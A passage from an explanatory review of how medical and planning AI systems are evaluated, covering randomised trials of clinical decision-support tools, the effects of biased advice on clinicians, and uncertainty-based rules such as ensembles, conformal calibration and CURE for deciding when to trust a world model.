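Such a rule can also preserve an outdated belief. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies patients a machine that adds oxygen to their blood if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the machines improve, these patients might do well on them, but the hospital would have no record of it.

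### Failures missing from the records

Monitoring can only count failures that somebody notices. NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo after a media report about a school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025). The 12 citations depended on someone recording the violation and the authorities acting on it. The citations and Austin's 19 incidents don't give a failure rate, because neither count comes with the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. In the sepsis studies by Wong and colleagues, a patient whom doctors never tested or treated for infection doesn't count as a case, so the statistics don't record a miss if the alert also fails to flag that patient. They may therefore leave out the patients most harmed by a missed diagnosis.

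Monitoring also cannot show what would have happened without the system. If a doctor examines a patient after an alert and the patient recovers, the alert may have saved the patient's life or made no difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider it more useful to compare death rates before and after a hospital introduces a system than to track accuracy alone. But the hospital may also have hired more nurses or changed its antibiotics in the same year. To separate the system's effect from such changes, they recommend giving it to some caregivers, chosen at random, and not to others.

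## Trials and experiments with people who receive recommendations

In the earlier drug example, drug A looked safer than B because doctors gave it mostly to mild cases. If the hospital had assigned drugs by coin toss, both drugs would have had about the same share of severe cases, and the hospital would have seen that B was better even if nobody had recorded severity. Randomising which doctors see a system's recommendations likewise makes the two groups similar, and a change of antibiotics during the trial would affect both.

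These trials test the doctor and the system together, because the patient's treatment depends on what the doctor does with the advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a large language model had a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who used the model got little or no benefit from it, although a test of the model alone would have suggested a large one.

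### How far the AI Clinician's advice moved doses

Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for sepsis patients shown on a computer. There were 24 patient scenarios, taken from real records. Each doctor treated 16 patients, the first four for practice, and saw different patients under four conditions:

- the patient's data alone
- the data and the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
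- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and an explanation, which listed the five measurements that best matched the typical patient in the same group

Other doctors saw the same patient under a different condition, so the researchers could measure how much the added information changed the dose. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the information had no effect.

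| Added information | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.87) | 0.04 (p = 0.20) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.01) |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The recommendations clearly influenced the doctors, and the explanations had no measurable additional effect. But the size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Increases and decreases in dose both count as positive changes, so chance differences between doctors also raise these averages. That may be why the 70 ml average for other doctors' doses is compatible with no effect.

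The advice also made the doctors agree more with each other when the recommended dose was lower than the usual one and less when it was higher, so such a system would not necessarily make treatment more uniform. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful did not follow the advice more closely than the others, which is a reason to distrust surveys of what users find helpful.

The experiment shows that the system can change what specialists prescribe, but it can't show whether their prescriptions got better or worse, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. The evidence for the system's benefit is retrospective and disputed.

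### Following part of the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, had 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud while making decisions about real sepsis cases with advice from the AI Clinician. The researchers sorted them into four groups. One group ignored the advice throughout, another accepted at least part of it in every decision, and a third either accepted or overrode each recommendation. The fourth group "negotiated", following some parts of a recommendation and changing, rejecting or postponing others. Explanations made clinicians more confident in the system but did not seem to affect how often they agreed with it.

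Negotiation is a problem for the retrospective evaluations because they estimate what would happen if doctors followed the policy completely. Suppose the system recommends a vasopressor and little fluid, and a doctor gives the vasopressor but keeps the fluid high. The patient receives a combination that the system did not recommend and the doctor would not otherwise have chosen. The estimated value of the policy doesn't apply to this combination, which could be better or worse than either the recommended treatment or the one the doctor would have chosen alone.

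### When the advice is wrong

To measure the harm from bad advice, researchers need cases with a known answer. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. Each clinician was to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the study.

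Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which were heatmaps on the chest X-ray marking the areas the prediction was based on. For a biased model, the heatmaps could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
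| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model's harm was about four times as large as the standard model's benefit. If a hospital's model behaved like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, the harm would cancel out the benefit when 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, of patients were in the biased group. With explanations, the figure is about 33%, but the intervals are wide. Explanations changed the biased model's harm by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

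Wrong suggestions can mislead specialists too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong this often, so the experiment measures how people react to errors rather than how often they occur.

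Two other experiments are more encouraging. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each doctor saw six dose recommendations written by the researchers themselves, two of which were dangerously high or low. Asked whether they would stop the system from giving the dose automatically, the doctors said they would for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If requests for a senior opinion are also counted, the doctors caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations and missed about six of the 76.

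But a doctor can reject a recommended dose and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues also measured how far each doctor moved toward the recommended dose after seeing it, as a fraction of the initial gap, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. Moving by the same fraction changes the dose more when the recommendation is extreme. The sample was small, so the researchers could have missed a real difference.

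*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and larger experiment, which used a system with natural weaknesses. On the records of 6,928 patients, the system's recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The experiment gave 228 US critical care physicians six such cases to decide. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have selected it 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw a less prescriptive kind of advice chose it only 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite recommendation, even a weak one, made physicians reconsider their own assessment.

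This result doesn't contradict the one from Jabbour and colleagues, because the comparisons differ. Jabbour's team compared clinicians who had bad advice with clinicians who had none, while the 31.8% figure is for a physician who always follows the advice. A physician can do better than that by rejecting some bad advice and still do worse than with no advice. The kind of error also matters. Festor's doctors could recognise an extreme dose from their training, but a high probability of pneumonia in an 85-year-old looks reasonable unless the clinician knows that the model gives it to everyone of that age.

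Explanations of AI advice have had mixed results, even when the advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) cites a test in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with plain predictions to 82.7%, though 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. These findings don't support relying on explanations to protect patients from a faulty model.

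### Insulin doses in hospital

Insulin dosing is a better test of a dosing system than sepsis treatment because a sensor shows within hours whether a dose worked. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes RL-DITR, the system in this field closest to a world model. RL-DITR learns which doses to give by trying them on a model of the patient, much as the Dreamer systems train a policy on predicted rollouts. In a trial with 16 hospital patients, average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre. All 16 patients received the system's doses, so the trial can't show how much their glucose would have fallen under ordinary hospital care.

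*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 149 patients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals. For five days, a machine-learning system recommended one group's daily insulin doses, and a doctor confirmed or changed them. Senior specialists chose the other group's doses. The main outcome was the share of time that a patient's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg per decilitre, measured by a sensor whose readings neither the patients nor the doctors could see.

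Glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The adjusted difference was 2.7 points in the system's favour (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided in advance to call the system "noninferior" if they could rule out a loss of more than 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. The system met this standard, because the largest loss in the interval is 2.7 points, or about 39 minutes a day. The interval also includes zero, so the trial does not show that the system is better than the specialists.

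The trial supports an earlier claim, based on past records, that the system matched senior doctors. This agreement is less surprising than it would be for the AI Clinician, because the claim was modest and the trial checked it with a quantity that the sensor measures directly. Doctors accepted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so patients received almost exactly the treatment the system proposed. One weakness is that the three specialists who set the doses in the comparison group were co-authors of the study.

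The results of other insulin trials should not simply be combined with those of this one. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) reviews randomised trials of systems ranging from advice for doctors to pumps that adjust insulin by themselves, and describes "AI-assisted" as a term that covers very different methods.

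### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and are not doctors. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the officer types during a visit. A green signal means no concerns, a yellow signal comes with optional advice, and a red signal comes with a warning that the officer must read before continuing.

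An early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the visit notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI staff wrote most of the study.

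*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial of almost the same tool with 9,691 patients. The health organisation PATH sponsored the trial, and some of the researchers worked for Penda. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the tool, because an officer who learned something from it would also use that knowledge with the next patient. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which officers had the tool.

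Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the AI tool and 2.0% of those without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the clinics' patients were unevenly split between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others, and any clinic with sicker patients could distort the unadjusted comparison.

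Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is fair in absolute terms, since their interval runs from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. But the baseline is only about 20 failures per 1,000, so the interval includes a large relative reduction.

The trial doesn't refute the earlier study either. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, failures would fall from 20 to about 17 per 1,000. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a much larger fall, from 20 to 10. Many patients also recover, or don't, regardless of what the officer does. The notes were again better in the trial, and the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis and treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Since the tool comments on what officers write, it could improve the notes more than the care.

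The officers also left much of the advice unused. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 20% fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the reviewers considered these choices justified in only 28% of cases. The radiologists made the opposite mistake. Timing may be one reason. Penda found during development that when a warning came late, the officer had often already told the patient what would happen next and was reluctant to take it back. Penda moved the checks earlier, but following a warning still means revising something the officer has just written, whereas the insulin system proposed a dose before the doctor had chosen one.

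*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes another randomised trial, which gave patients a chatbot to use before they saw a specialist. The specialists' notes showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests, treatment or other areas. The researchers take this as evidence that specialists did not copy the chatbot's assessments, but it also means the chatbot had no detectable effect on their decisions.

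For sepsis, the predicted benefits go much further beyond the evidence. In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues cited an estimate that models like the AI Clinician could reduce the death rate from about 13% to 5%, and noted that all such estimates came from past records. The experiments measured doctors' prescriptions for recorded or simulated sepsis patients, so they can't show whether the models would reduce deaths.

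### Rare harms, later versions and other hospitals

A trial large enough to detect an average benefit can easily miss a rare harm. None of the 75 patients assigned to the insulin system had severe low blood sugar, but there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no cases if the true risk were about 4%. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

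The results also apply to a particular version of the model and to users at a particular time. The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o with a fixed set of instructions, and a newer model might give better advice or make different mistakes. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who used it, which suggests that they learned to avoid some errors. Follow-ups of five or 14 days are too short to show whether officers would keep learning over several years or come to depend on the tool and lose skills.

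Randomisation removes confounding within a trial, but it doesn't prevent distribution shift when another hospital adopts the system. Penda's clinics are private and urban, and regular audits had already raised their standards, so the tool might help more in a clinic with weaker care. But it might help less where officers record too little for it to check. The insulin trial took place in specialist diabetes wards and excluded patients with severe kidney disease, serious infections or surgery during their stay. A surgical ward would therefore be using the system on patients the trial left out.

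## Tests of rules for when to trust a model

A system can check each recommendation it draws from its world model and, when the prediction looks unreliable, fall back on the usual action or ask a person. Such a rule could limit the harm when a hospital uses a system on patients its trials didn't include, if the check works for those patients.

### Disagreement and pessimism

One common check uses an *ensemble*, several networks trained on the same task from different starting weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the formulas. If M networks make the predictions f₁ to f_M for the same situation and action, then

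mean: μ = (f₁ + … + f_M) / M

disagreement: u = (|f₁ − μ|² + … + |f_M − μ|²) / M

Suppose three networks predict travel times of 19, 20 and 21 minutes for an avenue with many recorded trips, and 8, 16 and 24 minutes for a new tunnel with few. The mean predictions are 20 and 16 minutes, and the disagreements, measured as variance, are 0.7 and 43. Zidan and colleagues describe high disagreement as a sign that the networks are extrapolating beyond their data.

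This works only if the networks do not all make the same error. In the earlier example of wet mornings and school traffic, some networks might learn that rain causes the delay and others that school traffic does. They would then disagree about a wet morning in the holidays, and the check would work. But if their common design leads them all to learn that rain is the cause, they will agree even if they are wrong. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of safety risks, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem in systems that both predict and judge actions, where shared data can make both parts fail together.

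A pessimistic planner lowers the score of any action whose result is uncertain. MOPO, a method that Zidan and colleagues describe, subtracts from the predicted reward a penalty proportional to the ensemble's uncertainty. The developer chooses the size of the penalty, and in the tunnel example that choice determines the route. Adding one standard deviation (the square root of u) to each predicted time gives 20.8 minutes for the avenue and 22.5 for the tunnel, so the planner picks the avenue. Adding half a standard deviation gives 20.4 and 19.3, so it picks the tunnel.

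Other pessimistic rules penalise actions with few records, so they depend on measuring how much data there is for each action. If patients are sorted into a few hundred groups, a program can count the records for each treatment in each group. For a robot, no two camera images are identical, so the program has to estimate how often an action occurred in similar scenes, and that estimate can also be wrong.

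### A margin based on past errors

*Conformal calibration* sets the safety margin from errors the system has already made. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, each calibration case j has an error e_j, the gap between the predicted and true advantage of a proposed action over the usual one. It also has u_j, the system's own estimate of that error. The program sorts the differences q_j = e_j − u_j from smallest to largest and computes

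k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

margin for a new case = u + q(k), or zero if that is negative

where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the accepted failure rate and q(k) is the k-th smallest difference. With 19 cases and an α of 10%, k is 18. Suppose the 18th smallest difference is three minutes, and the app estimates its error for a new trip at two minutes. The margin is then five minutes, so the app recommends the new route only if it predicts a larger saving than that.

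If the new trip resembles the calibration trips, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order, so the chance that it lands above the 18th of the old differences is at most 2 in 20. This holds for any network, however poor, but not when the new trip is unlike the old ones, as on the morning of a marathon.

The 10% is also a share of all cases, not of the cases the rule accepts. If the app accepts 20 of 100 recommendations and the margin fails in ten of the 100, all ten failures could be among the 20. Calculating e_j requires knowing how both actions would have turned out. A benchmark with an answer key provides both outcomes, but a hospital sees only the result of the treatment it gave.

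All these rules also depend on having an acceptable fallback. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm but not for a car on a motorway. A person is not always a reliable fallback either, since clinicians in the earlier experiments became less accurate when they saw biased predictions. A system that hands a doubtful case to a person should perhaps withhold its recommendation.

### CURE

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, combine a check with rules for what to do when it fails. Their method, CURE, is for planners that generate a video of each action's result and score what happens in it. It measures support with the same ratio as importance sampling:

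α(scene, action) = p_planner(action | scene) / p_data(action | scene)

The ratio is large when the planner often chooses an action that the data rarely contain. The paper's bound on regret is

regret ≤ ε × ‖α_best − α_planner‖ + average of (predicted value of the best action − predicted value of the planner's choice)

Here ε is the model's typical error in scoring actions, after removing any error that is the same for every action. A traffic model that underestimates travel time by 15 minutes on every route therefore has an ε of zero. The double bars stand for a root-mean-square average over the training data.

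Nobody knows the best action in advance, so CURE compares the planner with each fixed action b in turn:

certificate for b = predicted gain over b − ε × ‖α_b − α_planner‖

The model passes if no certificate falls below zero by more than a small tolerance. Suppose ε is half a minute and the planner always prefers the bridge to the ring road. If 10% of recorded trips used the bridge and the rest used the ring road, the second term is 1.7 minutes. If only 0.5% used the bridge, it is 7.1 minutes. A predicted saving of three minutes passes only in the first case.

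CURE applies the check to three versions of the model. One learns from the data as they are, another gives more weight to rare actions, and the third continues training with most weight on the actions the planner chooses. If any version passes, CURE uses the one with the largest margin. If several actions then score nearly the same and the data support them, it runs more rollouts.

If no version passes, CURE collects new recordings of the actions that lack support. Suppose there are 10,000 recordings and ten possible actions, and the largest weight allowed is 20. Each action then needs 1 / (10 × 20) of the recordings, or 50. An action with only 20 recordings is 30 short, and CURE divides its budget among the actions in proportion to their shortages.

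Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ball, a simulated robot arm, and pushing blocks on a table, the last both in simulation and in real video. On their scale, the best available action has a regret of 0 and a random one averages 1. In simulated pushing, the 22% of decisions that passed the check had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Video quality did not identify good decisions, since the 22% whose videos best matched reality by a standard pixel measure had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

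Part of the gap between 0.06 and 0.38 reflects differences between datasets. The researchers varied the share of recordings that departed from a default action. The check passed 37% of decisions when that share was a quarter, but only 4% when it was one in 200, so many of the trusted decisions came from models with better data. Still, among the decisions of any one model, a higher certificate was associated with lower regret (a correlation of −0.40), while the pixel measure had almost no relation to regret (−0.03).

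The next table gives the average regret across four tasks.

| Share of recordings with other actions | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More rollouts only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New recordings where needed | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Pessimistic score from ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
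| Recorded policy | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With very little support, most of the improvement came from having 300 new recordings, rather than from how they were chosen. In simulated pushing, choosing them by CURE's rule reduced regret to 0.30, and spreading them evenly over all actions reduced it to 0.31. Kim and colleagues attribute the small difference to a lack of data for nearly every action.

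In the last row, the recorded policy did almost as badly as random choice because the test scenes required actions it rarely took. A system that fell back on that policy whenever the check failed would therefore have done much worse than one that followed the model's predictions anyway.

CURE and Dual-Frontier are recent preprints, and the results for each come from its developers' own experiments. In CURE's tests, the planner made only one choice per video. The real videos showed only the actions the robot had taken, so a separate model estimated the results of the other actions.

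### Why more rollouts don't remove bias

In the earlier example, the app predicts a 10% chance that the bridge is closed, when the true figure is 20%. The average of its rollouts for the bridge approaches 16.8 minutes, less than the avenue's 20, but the bridge's true average is 21.6. Increasing the number of rollouts from 100 to 10,000 reduces the typical random error from about 1.4 minutes to 0.14, which increases the app's confidence in the wrong route.

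Kim and colleagues found this pattern in simulated pushing. For the model trained on the planner's choices, using 16 rollouts per action instead of one reduced regret from 0.17 to 0.12 when 5% of recordings contained other actions. When only 0.5% did, regret stayed above 0.68, and comparing more candidate actions did not help either.

The spread of the rollouts can also be misleading. *CaliBench* (2026) had six video generators produce 32 videos for each of nine scenes with uncertain results, such as a roulette spin. The generators concentrated on a few outcomes instead of matching the true range. A planner that judges risk by the worst of its rollouts could therefore miss a bad outcome.

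### Dual-Frontier's results with software tools

Zhu and colleagues tested their rule on the function-calling tasks described earlier. The agent first proposes a call. A separate world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, then suggests a revision and scores how much better it would be. The system accepts the revision only if

predicted gain − margin for model error − margin for random error > 0

and otherwise keeps the agent's own call. The researchers set the first margin by conformal calibration on 20% of the requests in each benchmark and tested the rule on the rest. The second margin shrinks as the world model repeats its evaluation.

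With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, average success on three benchmarks was 63% for the agent alone, 51% when it always followed the world model, and 92% with the rule. When the agent accepted every revision with a positive predicted gain, with no margin required, success was 85%. By these figures, most of the improvement over the agent alone came from the world model's scores, and the margins added seven points.

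The published figures contradict each other, however. On the benchmark BFCL, Zhu and colleagues report the following for Llama.

| | Revisions accepted | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0% | 69.1% |
| Always follow the world model | 100% | 22.5% |
| Follow it when its confidence is high | 99.5% | 35.1% |
| Dual-Frontier | 55.6% | 78.1% |

According to the paper, every rule chooses between the same two calls for each request, so changing the choice for 0.5% of requests can't raise success by 12.6 points. Dual-Frontier's figure is also too high. The revisions were correct for at most 22.5% of requests, and the rule left 44.4% of requests to the agent, so success could not exceed 66.9% even if the agent had been right on all of those. Some of these numbers or the description of the experiment must be wrong, so the 92% needs checking before anyone relies on it.

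Zhu and colleagues also tested the approach in small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions. Accepting every predicted improvement led to harmful choices in 5.1% of 11,520 requests, and the rule reduced this to 0.3%. That result does not depend on the benchmark figures, but it is weak evidence about larger systems.

Some independent evidence supports the finding that a world model can make an agent worse. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents built on image-reading language models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. On average, most did worse with the copy than without it, though the GPT-5 models were an exception. The study did not test Dual-Frontier's rule, and newer models may use such a tool better.

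### Estimates far from the training data

The main objection to these safeguards is that uncertainty estimates are least reliable where they matter most. Zidan and colleagues note that a single network tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that depend on the model to detect its own errors. In their pushing task, regret was 0.38 when new recordings were collected where the model was most uncertain, and 0.30 when they were collected where the data lacked support.

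Their answer is to measure support from the training data. This is an improvement, but the ratio α compares only how often actions occur in a given scene, not how unusual the scene is. Maes and colleagues found that a new background colour alone could severely reduce a planner's success. If the pushing actions were the same as before, the ratio might give no warning. The estimate of p_data also comes from a fitted model, which may be wrong about such a scene too. Conformal calibration addresses this problem by using real errors, but only for cases like those in the calibration set.

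Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, argue that a video model can learn to estimate its own reliability. Ensembles take too much computation for models with billions of weights, so they train another network to predict the probability that each small part of a generated video is accurate. One version of its loss is (predicted probability − result)², where the result is 1 if that part is accurate and 0 if it is not. If 70% of similar parts are accurate, a prediction of 0.7 gives the lowest average loss. The researchers report that the network's estimates remained calibrated in tests with a real robot under unfamiliar conditions.

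That is evidence against the claim that such estimates always fail on new inputs. But the additional network also learned from a limited set of recordings, and it estimates how accurate the picture is, while planning requires an estimate of whether an error would change the chosen action.

Even a good estimate of uncertainty may be a poor guide to danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing an area with fixed and moving obstacles. The robot collided in 26% of 200 runs with no penalty for uncertainty, and in 34% with a strong penalty on ensemble disagreement. The increase from 52 to 68 collisions could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the penalty reduced collisions as intended. Wang's explanation is that the penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, which can include places next to a wall.

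Penalising short distances to obstacles reduced collisions to 1%, and a small network trained on past collisions reduced them to 14%. The first result is unsurprising because a collision is almost defined by distance to an obstacle. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't see everything and costs change abruptly, and says that uncertainty penalties give more sensible results elsewhere. The practical lesson for developers is to check whether a warning signal predicts recorded failures before giving it to a planner.

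### Failures that pass every check

A rule that checks only a model's predictions can't detect a wrong objective. A driver with 30 minutes to catch a train should take a slower avenue over a bridge that is faster on average but closes on 10% of mornings, because a closure would make them miss the train. A planner that minimises average travel time still recommends the bridge. If the model has ample data and predicts the closure rate exactly, that recommendation passes every such rule.

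The checks can also miss a mistake in how an agent uses a correct prediction. For example, the agents that did worse with an exact copy of their environment had a model that would always have stayed within a limit on error.

An unrecorded common cause is harder to notice. In the earlier example of the two drugs, A looked safer although B was better. With 500 patients on each drug, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 20 percentage points in favour of A. Both drugs are well represented in the records, and networks trained on these records without data on severity would all favour A. CURE does not protect against this, because Kim and colleagues assume that the records are enough to identify an action's effect.

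A sepsis system from 2021 had this problem despite careful estimates of uncertainty. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) recalculated the value of each treatment on 100 random resamples of their patients. The system then labelled doses as accepted, rejected or absent from the data. It classified 69.9% of the doctors' choices as inferior with 99% confidence.

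The researchers warn that resampling can't detect bias in the original records, since every resample contains the same bias. They also found that confounding made the system favour too little treatment when it grouped very ill patients with healthier ones. Grouping patients by better measurements reduced this bias, but can't correct for anything the doctors saw that nobody recorded.
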